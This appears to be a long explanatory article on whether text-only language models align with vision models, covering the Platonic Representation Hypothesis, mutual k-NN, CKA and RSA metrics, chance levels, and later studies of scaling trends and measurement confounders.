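# Do language models trained only on text align with vision models?

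## What is compared when a text-only model is matched with a vision model

A text-only language model is trained without images, usually by predicting the next word in text. A vision model is trained on images and turns each one into a list of numbers. A language model can also turn a caption into such a list. When researchers give a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the matching captions, photographs with similar lists tend to have captions with similar lists.

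*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 position paper from MIT, made the idea widely known. In it, Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that neural networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world that produces the data. The title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. On this view, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same things. They tested the idea across vision and language on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, a set that later papers call WIT-1024.

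*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the comparison with a captioned photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest picture in the vision model may show another car, and the nearest caption in the language model may belong to that same picture, which counts as a match. In a collection of a million items, the nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car in a different pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they don't count as a match because they are different items.

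### How a picture and a caption become vectors

Most of the models in these studies are transformers, networks that split an input into pieces and pass the pieces through a stack of layers. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches, and a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces one vector per piece, so a caption of twelve tokens has twelve vectors at layer 1, another twelve at layer 2, and so on.

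To compare whole pictures with whole captions, researchers need one vector per item. Reducing many vectors to one is called pooling, and the result is the item's embedding at that layer. For the vision model, Huh and colleagues used the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and summarizes the image. For the language model, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in the caption. Transformers tend to produce a few outlying features, so they truncated extreme values and then scaled every vector to length one. The two embeddings can differ in size. Koepke and colleagues list 768 numbers for the vision model DINOv2-base and 3,200 for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

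The choice of pooling can decide the result. When Huh and colleagues used only the last token of the caption, they found no strong sign of alignment. The last token did work when they wrapped the caption in a prompt about an image, though scores were slightly lower than with averaging. Pooling matters on the vision side too. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) reports how well one vision encoder, MAE, can be matched to text without paired examples, using an error score that gives the fraction of candidates closer than the true match. The error was 0.037 with the class token and 0.181 with the average over patches from the same network. A low alignment score for a pair of models can therefore reflect a poor summary of what one of them contains.

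Any single vector also discards detail about where things are in the picture. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the usual neighbour comparison but scores the similarity of two images patch by patch to preserve fine visual resemblance.

### Kinds of vision encoder

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector. What matters here is how much language went into its training.

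- Self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels or captions. DINOv2, the usual choice in this field, learns to give consistent outputs for different crops of one picture. DINOv3 is its successor.
- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, learns by reconstruction. The training procedure hides part of an image and the network fills in the missing pixels.
- Label-trained encoders learn to sort images into categories that people have named. Huh and colleagues included encoders trained on ImageNet-21K, a large labelled collection.
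- Language-supervised encoders learn from images paired with text. CLIP is the standard example: training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions.

CLIP cannot count as independent evidence that vision and language arrive at the same structure. It is trained to represent images close to their captions, so any agreement with a separate language model may come from the captions. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP encoders aligned better with language models than other vision encoders did, and that this alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classification. The drop is only suggestive, because further training changes an encoder in many ways at once.

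Encoders trained on ImageNet labels receive no sentences, but language still influences their training. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and those categories determine which images the network has to tell apart. DINOv2 and MAE give a cleaner test because they train without labels.

CLIP is still useful as a reference point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) treats DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE as purely visual, and separately compares CLIP's image vectors with those of CLIP's own text encoder, which gives the score of a system built to align images and text. Another way to isolate the effect of captions is to add them to an encoder trained without them. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports finetuning self-supervised encoders to match photographs with their captions,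 discarding the extra layer that did the matching, and repeating the same tests on the encoder alone. Those tests use single words rather than captions, and measure whether vision and text models agree on which words are related.

### What "language-only" leaves in

In this field, a language-only model is one trained without image input. Huh and colleagues found their cross-modal trend using three such families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA.

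The training data of a text-only model still contains a great deal of visual information, put into words by people who could see. Web text includes picture captions, product descriptions, code that draws shapes, and alternative text written for readers who cannot see an image. Training sets commonly include Wikipedia, so a language model may have been trained on some of the WIT-1024 captions before the test. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce a broad correspondence between categories in the two kinds of model.

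The finding still supports a narrower claim, that training on human writing can recover part of the structure that training on pictures recovers. These experiments provide no evidence about a learner without access to human descriptions of the visible world.

The label "language model" no longer reliably means a model trained only on text. Huh and colleagues already named GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA as systems that handle images and text together, and many later models do the same. Such a model is not language-only even when it is tested on captions alone, because image training may have altered the weights that process text. Names can also mislead, since two models' names may differ only by "VL". Herbst and colleagues, for example, use Qwen3-Embedding-8B as a text model and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B as an explicitly aligned vision-language model.

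### Agreement, maps and knowledge

Writers use "alignment" and related terms for three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the two models agree on which items are similar and which are not. The second is that a simple map, typically a single matrix, can turn one model's vectors into usable vectors for the other. The third is that the text model can correctly answer questions about how things look. Huh and colleagues cite work of all three kinds as signs of convergence. Besides their own nearest-neighbour comparisons, they mention a study that passed image features into a language model through one linear projection, and another that had language models depict things by writing code.

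A linear map can exist between two models' spaces even when the nearest neighbours in them differ. Suppose a vision model places picture A at (0, 0), picture B at (1, 0) and picture C at (0, 2), so picture A's nearest neighbour is picture B. Suppose a language model places the three captions at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), so caption A's nearest neighbour is caption C. A matrix that divides the first coordinate by ten still maps every caption exactly onto its picture. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, does not detect the difference in neighbours because it treats two spaces as alike whenever an invertible linear map joins them (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

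Two models can also agree on which items are similar without a linear map between their representations. For example, the same items could be spaced evenly along a straight line in one model and, in the same order, along a half-circle in the other. Every item has the same neighbours in both, but no single matrix, with or without an offset, turns either arrangement into the other.

A map from one model's vectors to the other's counts as evidence of alignment only if it works on items that were not used to fit it. With 1,024 captions and 3,200 numbers in each caption's vector, there will almost always be a matrix that sends the captions exactly onto their images, even if the pairs are shuffled. Maps also have a direction, unlike neighbour agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) measures alignment by predicting one model's features from the other's. Averaging several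 captions of an image improved the prediction of text features from image features, and averaging several images for a caption improved prediction in the other direction.

Knowledge of appearance is even more loosely related to representational similarity. A language model can answer that flamingos are pink because the sentence is common in its training text, yet group its flamingo captions by country or species name, where a vision model would group them by colour and posture. Koepke and colleagues point to two studies in which models functioned similarly although their internal representations did not match. Conversely, a text embedding model may place "apple" near "pear" and far from "lorry", much as a vision model does with the pictures, but be unable to answer questions. The shared position also doesn't specify the fruit's colour. Huh and colleagues note on their project page that a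 photograph shows whether an apple is red or green, which the word "apple" leaves open.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can subtract a vector of 3,200 numbers from a vector of 768, and the individual numbers have no common meaning. The comparison therefore goes through a kernel, a table that holds one model's similarity for every pair of items. For photographs $x_i$ with captions $y_i$, Huh and colleagues define

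$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j)\rangle, \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j)\rangle.$$

Here $f$ stands for the model and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. For vectors of length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With $n$ items, both tables are $n \times n$ however many entries the vectors have, and they can be compared because photograph $i$ is paired with caption $i$. If the two models are aligned, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the text model's table should be close to the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in the vision model's table.

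The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mutual k-NN score, uses only the top of each row. For every item, list the $k$ most similar photographs and the $k$ most similar captions, leaving out the item itself. Then count how many items appear on both lists, divide by $k$, and average over all items:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

$N_{\text{img}}(i)$ and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$. The score runs from 0, no shared neighbours anywhere, to 1, identical lists throughout.

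Six photographs are enough to work through the comparison by hand. In this invented example, the vision model relies mainly on the scene, and the language model gives more weight to the subject. With $k = 2$, the lists might be as follows.

| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | On both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cat on a sofa | B, F | B, C | B | 1/2 |
| B. Dog on a sofa | A, F | A, C | A | 1/2 |
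| C. Dog on a beach | D, E | B, D | D | 1/2 |
| D. Surfer on a beach | C, E | C, E | C, E | 1 |
| E. Fishing boat on a beach | C, D | D, F | D | 1/2 |
| F. Toy boat on a sofa | A, B | D, E | none | 0 |

The shares add up to 3, and dividing by the 6 items gives a score of 0.5. The toy boat adds nothing to the total because its photograph belongs with the sofas and its caption with the boats.

Half of all neighbours in common sounds like a lot, but in so small a set most of it is luck. Suppose someone shuffles the captions, so that photograph and text have nothing to do with each other. Any given item has $n-1$ possible neighbours, of which $k$ are on its photograph list. Each of the $k$ places on the caption list then has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of landing on one of them. The expected number of shared neighbours is $k^2/(n-1)$, and dividing by $k$ leaves

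$$\text{chance level} = \frac{k}{n-1}.$$

The score expected by chance is 2/5, or 0.4, for the six photographs and 10/1,023, or 0.0098, for the usual setting of ten neighbours among 1,024 items. In the usual setting, the two models would by chance share no neighbours for about nine items in ten. Gröger and colleagues prove the result for independent samples and also give the variance for a single item. If items behave independently, their formula implies that the average over 1,024 items would typically differ from 0.0098 by only about 0.001. The best-known score on WIT-1024, about 0.16, is therefore far above chance for any pair of layers fixed in advance, although it means that the models share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

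Some papers subtract the chance level from the score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares families of language models word by word, rescales the score as $(m-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa = k/(n-1)$ is the chance level. Chance then becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. The score for the six photographs drops from 0.5 to 0.17. With 1,024 items, the correction changes a score by at most about 0.009, according to Koepke and colleagues.

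The formula also shows why a mutual k-NN score means little without $k$ and the size of the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbours. Ten neighbours are roughly the nearest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.001% of a gallery of a million, so the larger gallery makes the comparison much stricter.

### What CKA and RSA measure instead

Mutual k-NN ignores everything beyond the $k$-th neighbour. It also ignores how near the neighbours are and their order within a list, so {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as identical. Two other measures use the whole table.

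Centred kernel alignment, CKA, treats the two kernels as two long lists of numbers and computes the cosine between them. First it shifts each table so that every row and column averages zero. With $\bar K$ for the shifted image table and $\bar L$ for the shifted text table,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

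Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly leaves the CKA value unchanged, but stretching it along one direction can change the value. Large entries dominate the sums, so CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which items differ most and can miss mismatches in the smaller differences. In one pairing of DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, Koepke and colleagues found that the top three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight.

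Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of items in each model, ranks the distances within each model, and correlates the two sets of ranks. For 1,024 items, there are 523,776 pairs. RSA uses only the order of the distances, not their size. It counts every pair equally, including pairs of unrelated items.

The six photographs show how the measures differ. Suppose the three beach scenes were moved ten times farther from the three sofa scenes in the vision model's representation. The neighbour lists would stay the same, so the mutual k-NN score would too. If every distance between the groups was already larger than every distance within them, RSA could change only if the nine beach-sofa pairs changed order among themselves. After the move, CKA would depend almost entirely on whether the language model also separates sofas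 from beaches.

Huh and colleagues settled on mutual k-NN after CKA, a stricter measure, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter, which is a fair reason to compare neighbours instead. Their own comparison of several metrics also found that the strength of cross-modal alignment depends on the metric and on how the vision model was trained. If alignment appears under one measure and fades under another, the difference may indicate something about whether the models share structure among near or distant items, and in coarse or fine detail.

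### Which layers

Each score also compares one layer from each model, and nobody knows beforehand which layers will agree most. The usual protocol compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 36 give 864 pairs, and taking the highest of so many scores raises the result even for unrelated models.

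Herbst and colleagues published the score for every pair of layers, not just the highest. On WIT-1024, agreement between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B appeared mainly in the later layers and peaked at 0.143, between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. The final layers never gave the highest score in their comparisons and sometimes scored far below it. When the researchers compressed the vectors before comparing them, about 100 dimensions were enough to keep most of the agreement. The language models' uncompressed vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

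## Whether alignment rises as models grow

Besides measuring alignment, Huh and colleagues predicted that vision and language models would grow more alike as they became larger and better, and gave three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network can express a wider range of functions, so training is more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

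They also expected alignment to have a limit. A picture and its caption don't carry the same information, so two models can align only as far as the shared information and each model's capacity allow.

They first tested only vision models, running 78 of them on 1,000 photographs of places and on 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved when a model reached at least 80% of the best model's score. The models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. The test across vision and language took the same approach.

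### The 2024 result

Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with label-trained, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP vision encoders of several sizes. They measured alignment on WIT-1024 using ten nearest neighbours and kept the best-aligned pair of layers for each pair of models.

They plotted these scores against skill at predicting text, not against the number of parameters. To measure that skill, they ran each language model on 4 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and calculated its bits per byte:

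$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. A byte is about one letter of English. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8 bits per byte, and better predictions lower the score. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text into different tokens. The chart shows 1 minus bits per byte, so better models appear further to the right.

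Alignment rose roughly linearly as language modelling improved. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP encoders aligned most closely, though their lead shrank after further training on ImageNet.

The rise in alignment was clearest when the measure was limited to close neighbours. Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near each other in both models, and varied how many neighbours counted as near. The trend was inconclusive with several hundred neighbours and became steadily clearer as they reduced the number.

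They then tested whether alignment rises with ability on tasks other than predicting text. They added newer model families, including OLMo, Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA 3, and measured alignment with DINOv2. The tasks were HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. HellaSwag scores rose linearly with alignment, while GSM8K scores stayed low across the less aligned models and climbed steeply among the most aligned. Koepke and colleagues later fitted a straight line to each relationship using 19 of the 2024 models. HellaSwag scores explained 75% of the variation in alignment, but GSM8K scores explained only 34%.

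### Which encoder reached 0.16

Huh and colleagues write that alignment in their main chart "only reaches a score of 0.16", but they don't say which vision encoder produced that score. The chart includes CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so a CLIP score would be weak evidence about models that learned from images alone.

The 0.16 score probably came from DINOv2 rather than CLIP, though this is an inference. Using the same protocol, Koepke and colleagues measured 0.135 between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B. That pair combines the second smallest of the four DINOv2 sizes with one of the smaller language models, so a stronger pair could plausibly reach 0.16. CLIP encoders seem to score higher. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B with its main vision encoder, which is not CLIP, and 0.210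 for language models with CLIP's ViT-H encoder. The settings may differ from those of 2024, but if the 0.16 had come from CLIP, the DINOv2 scores in the same chart would have to be lower still, which is unlikely given that a modest DINOv2 pair scored 0.135.

### Newer language models fall below the line

Two years later, Koepke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 language models. Of these, 19 came from the 2024 paper and 36 were newer, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-4, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They kept the same images, captions and number of neighbours, and used four sizes of DINOv2 as the vision models.

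They measured language ability on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting alignment from the benchmark score. They then extended the line and checked how well it predicted the alignment of the 36 newer models. The table gives the results averaged over the four DINOv2 sizes.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² on the 19 older models | R² on the 36 newer models |
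|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday plausibility | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The name R² suggests a square, which could not be negative. For a line fitted to the same points on which it is judged, R² does lie between 0 and 1. The last column judges a line fitted to other models, using

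$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the measured alignment of a newer model, $\hat a_i$ is the value the old line predicts for it, and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of all the newer models. The fraction compares the line's total squared error with the error from guessing $\bar a$ for every model. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a line that does only as well as guessing the average gives 0. The −1.75 for GSM8K means the line's total squared error was 2.75 times that of guessing the average. The 0.30 for HellaSwag means it was 70% as large.

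Alignment can still be rising when R² is negative. Suppose three newer models have alignment scores of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15, and the line fitted to older models predicts 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18. Better models still have higher alignment, and the predictions correlate perfectly with the actual scores. But every prediction is 0.03 too high, while no score is more than 0.01 from the average, so R² is −12.5. Errors from a line that is too high or too low reduce R² as much as equally large errors from a wrong slope, and the reduction is greater when the new models' scores are close together.

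The claim that alignment has levelled off therefore also rests on the plots. The newer models in these plots that beat LLaMA-3-70B, the strongest older model, were no more aligned with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues describe the newer models' alignment scores as saturating or even falling. The same happened with all four sizes of DINOv2, so the choice of a small vision model does not explain it.

Another possible explanation is post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. It might move a model's representations away from those of vision models while raising its benchmark scores. Koepke and colleagues separated 25 recent base models, which had no such training, from 20 post-trained ones. The old line failed for the base models too, with R² from −1.34 to −5.11 on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, so post-training can't be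 the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because R² was lower for the post-trained group on all six benchmarks, although Koepke and colleagues describe the difference between the groups as having no consistent sign. Some of that difference may reflect how widely the scores in each group vary.

The split also weakens the partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext, because R² was negative for both groups there too (−0.23 and −0.27 for the base models). A pooled set can have a positive R² even when each group's is negative, because the denominator of R² depends on the spread of the models under test. When alignment was measured with RSA or CKA instead of neighbour overlap, and corrected for chance, the line did not predict the newer models on any of the six benchmarks. The CKA result is not very informative, because the 19 older models had shown hardly any trend under that measure. Under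 RSA, the older models had shown a clear trend, with an R² of 0.69 on Wikitext, but the newer models did not continue it.

The experiment did not test what happens when both kinds of model improve. The 2024 prediction was that vision and language models would become more aligned as both improved, but here DINOv2 stayed fixed while the language models changed. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed encoder can cap the score, and they leave joint scaling to later work. They also found that the trend depends on how many neighbours are compared. In a gallery of a million items, it disappeared with ten neighbours and returned when the neighbourhood was 1% of the gallery.

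The choice of benchmark also matters. A small model can learn to solve arithmetic problems from a larger model's worked answers, and there is no obvious reason for this to change how it arranges captions of churches and birds. Its GSM8K score would then rise without its alignment with vision models rising. This could explain why the line fit worst on GSM8K and best on Wikitext, which measures the same skill that Huh and colleagues plotted on their horizontal axis.

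### Whether noisy captions hide the trend

Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions affected the result. They measured how well 21 generative language models, from the old BLOOMZ family to recent Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models, aligned with DINOv3. Besides WIT, they used CC3M, with short captions written by a model, and DOCCI, with long, detailed descriptions written by people. They drew five random samples of 1,024 pairs each from CC3M and DOCCI, but could do only one run on WIT-1024. They correlated alignment with accuracy on MMLU.

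The table's last column gives the approximate 95% range from the standard formula for 21 independent models. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
| WIT | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
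| DOCCI, full | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.32 to 0.85 |

When the ARC science questions replaced MMLU, scores correlated with alignment at 0.73 on DOCCI. The correlation was positive but weaker on WIT, and there was little consistent relationship on CC3M. GSM8K scores did not correlate significantly with alignment on DOCCI, and showed no consistent correlation on the other datasets.

The result for the shortened captions is evidence against length as the reason DOCCI and WIT differ. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend still holds in newer models when captions are clean and describe what is visible. This fits WIT, whose captions come from Wikipedia articles and often name a thing without describing the picture. In the English part of WIT, Koepke and colleagues counted 2,716 images captioned "coat of arms" and 2,361 captioned "Town hall". No language model, however capable, can tell from "Town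 hall" whether the building is brick or stone. Alignment would then level off because the captions contain too little information about the images, which is the limit Huh and colleagues had anticipated.

CC3M fits this explanation less well. A model generated its captions to describe the photographs, so they should be more visual than Wikipedia's, yet they had the weakest correlation of all. The collections also contain different photographs. Only the comparison between full and shortened DOCCI captions uses the same photographs, and the correlation barely changed in that comparison. Writing new captions for the WIT photographs, with everything else unchanged, would test more directly whether the wording weakened the trend.

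The sample is also small, at 21 models. The ranges for WIT and DOCCI mostly overlap, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because the models aren't independent observations. Several come from the same family and share training text and methods.

On WIT, the two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. A correlation of 0.46 between MMLU and alignment can coexist with a strongly negative R² for extrapolation, as in the example of the three models. The correlation means that better models in this set tended to have somewhat higher alignment, while the R² from Koepke and colleagues means that newer models had less alignment than the trend among older models predicted. Among the 19 older models, the R² of 0.43 for MMLU corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, the same as on DOCCI for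 the later set. That would fit a trend that weakened on Wikipedia captions and held up on better ones, although the two studies used different vision encoders and language models.

Noisy captions are a reasonable explanation for part of the levelling-off on WIT, but it is still unknown whether the 2024 trend continues on good captions. Fitting a line to the older models on DOCCI and checking whether the newer ones fall on it would settle this, but Herbst and colleagues did not report that test. Their set includes both early and recent models, so a positive correlation across it could come mainly from the gap between the weak early models and all the later ones.

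### Size as a cause

All these results compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. A language model released in 2025 was usually trained on more text than one released in 2022, with more careful filtering and a different training recipe, and it may or may not have more parameters. All of these differences can affect how well a model predicts text, so when alignment rises with that skill, the cause could be size, data, or another factor that improves both prediction and alignment. More parameters usually mean more layers and longer vectors, which can raise a similarity score even when the models match no better. Calibration addresses this last problem.

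To isolate the effect of size, researchers would train one architecture at several sizes on the same text, with everything else held fixed. In a second experiment, they would keep the size fixed and vary the amount and kind of text. Comparing models within a family comes closer to the first experiment than comparing models across families, but each family has few models, and developers sometimes change the training data between sizes.

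A small text model can align with vision models better than a much larger one. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes a text model with 109 million parameters that scores 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 600 times its size. The small model also scores higher with MAE and with CLIP's image encoders, for example 0.230 to 0.210 with ViT-H. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict the vector of one piece or version of an input from the vector of another, rather than to predict the next word.

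The small model differed from the large one in its training text as well as its training objective. It learned from the kind of text people put next to pictures, taken from 940 million images on the web. Ordinary language models learn from a much broader mixture that includes legal documents and computer code. The result doesn't separate the effects of the objective and the text, but either effect would mean that size is not the only route to alignment, or the most efficient one. Huh and colleagues allowed for this when they argued that scale is sufficient for convergence even if it isn't efficient, and that methods can differ in how much scale they need. The small model's result therefore doesn't contradict their claim that alignment rises with size for a given method.

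Herbst and colleagues found no correlation between alignment and GSM8K scores, which also counts against a general link between alignment and capability. If a broad improvement in ability brought language models closer to vision models, arithmetic should improve along with alignment. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge of the world, which vision models partly share, and that arithmetic depends on it less. Training aimed at arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, alignment follows a model's knowledge of the things in the captions more closely than its general ability. The link Huh and colleagues found with GSM8K may have arisen because the better models of 2024 were better at everything.

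### Whether vision models move towards language

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (May 2026) argued that models of images and of three-dimensional shapes move toward the structure of language rather than meeting it halfway. They call language the attractor of this convergence. The title refers to Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language mean the limits of his world.

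Mutual k-NN can't test this, because it gives the same number whichever model comes first. Zhang and colleagues instead used cycle k-NN, another measure from the 2024 paper, which does depend on the order. From vision to language, they found each item's ten nearest captions, then the ten nearest photographs for each of those ten items. The score is the share of items whose own photograph appears in at least one of these lists. From language to vision, the first step uses photographs and the second uses captions.

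Across 22 vision models and 29 language models tested on WIT-1024, the average success rate was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 in the other direction. These rates can't be compared with mutual k-NN scores, because having ten chances to return makes success much easier. Two unrelated models would have a rate of about 0.09. The gap between the directions averaged about 0.01, and the rate from vision to language was higher in 530 of the 638 pairs of models.

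A gap this consistent probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of representation, but it does not show whether that difference is changing, because the measurements are snapshots of finished models. Model size is the only thing in the data that could stand in for change over time. If vision models approached language as they improved, we would expect the gap to change with size. Zhang and colleagues found no such change across models ranging from vision models of 5.7 million parameters to language models of 72 billion, which they present as a sign of robustness.

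The paper's own explanation of the gap doesn't require an attractor either. At the layers where alignment was highest, the language models packed their vectors more closely together than the vision models did. In experiments with artificial data, making one set of points more compact than its partner, with everything else matched, produced a gap in the same direction. The gap widened as the difference in density grew. A vision model and a language model whose representations had never grown more similar could therefore give the same result.

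Other details in Zhang and colleagues' results are reasons for caution. They prove that with a single neighbour the two directions must give the same score, barring ties, yet they report a statistically significant positive gap between them. Their average mutual k-NN score between vision and language models is 0.385, more than twice the best score in the 2024 paper, which used the same 1,024 pairs and number of neighbours. Their individual scores also place CLIP-B/16 well below MAE-B/16, although CLIP encoders aligned best in the 2024 paper. A different measure may explain some of this, but the numbers need an independent check before anyone draws conclusions from a difference of 0.01.

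They also point out that language models are more aligned with one another than vision models are, with average mutual k-NN scores of 0.562 and 0.502. They take this as a sign that language models are already near the attractor. But all 29 language models learned by predicting the next token, while the vision models were trained in several different ways, and that difference alone could make the language models more alike.

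*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* earlier found an asymmetry in how well the two kinds of model predict each other's features, rather than in their neighbours. Even early layers of language models could predict the features of late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted language features poorly at every depth. This result concerns where in each network the shared information appears. To tell whether one kind of model moves toward the other over time, researchers would need to measure the same models repeatedly during training and check whether the vision model's neighbourhoods change to match the language model's more than the reverse.

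## Whether chance, model width or model depth explains the scores

Larger models tend to have longer vectors and more layers, both of which can raise alignment scores without any real match, so scores could rise with model size because of the measurement alone. Gröger and colleagues call these effects the width and depth confounders. They worked out how strongly each affects different measures, then repeated the 2024 experiment with a correction for both.

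### How width raises CKA

Width inflates CKA through the diagonal of each similarity table, which holds each item's similarity to itself. Suppose two models produce unrelated random vectors, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These features are called isotropic Gaussian because they vary equally in every direction. If each vector has $d$ entries, an item's inner product with itself is about $d$, while its inner product with another item averages 0 and is typically about $\sqrt d$ in size.

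With $n$ items, the diagonal adds about $nd^2$ to each table's sum of squares, and the other entries add about $n^2d$. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel. The diagonal products are all positive and add up to about $nd^2$. This leaves

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 items, the result is 4,096/5,120, or 0.8. This value is calculated for idealized random features, not measured on real models. On the same features, mutual k-NN with ten neighbours stays near 0.01, because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

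Width also inflates the scores of related models. If two models would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited items, the same arithmetic gives them a score of about $(d+0.25n)/(d+n)$ on $n$ items, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. With 1,024 items, that is 0.40 for vectors of 256 entries and 0.85 for vectors of 4,096. An unrelated pair with 4,096 entries scores 0.80, twice as high as the related pair with 256. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for features of this kind, CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of items stays fixed, whatever the score would be with unlimited items.

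Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles of the pairing:

$$\text{chance level of CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}.$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their items differ substantially. Two models with 4,096 entries per vector but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance level of only about 0.05 on 1,024 items. But width does have an effect in real networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within the same family on WIT-1024, the score needed to beat chance rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

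Some measures that use the whole table avoid the problem. Unbiased CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts for the remaining bias, so its scores average zero under shuffling. RSA never uses the diagonal, and in simulations with unrelated features its scores stayed near zero at every width.

### How depth raises the maximum

Gröger and colleagues also put an upper limit on the best score that a search through all pairs of layers is expected to find between unrelated models:

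$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much the scores fluctuate and $C$ is a constant. The limit grows slowly with $M$. Going from two 2-layer models to two 128-layer models increases the number of pairs from 4 to 16,384, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only rises from 1.2 to 3.1. In simulations over that range, the maximum CKA between random features still rose noticeably with depth.

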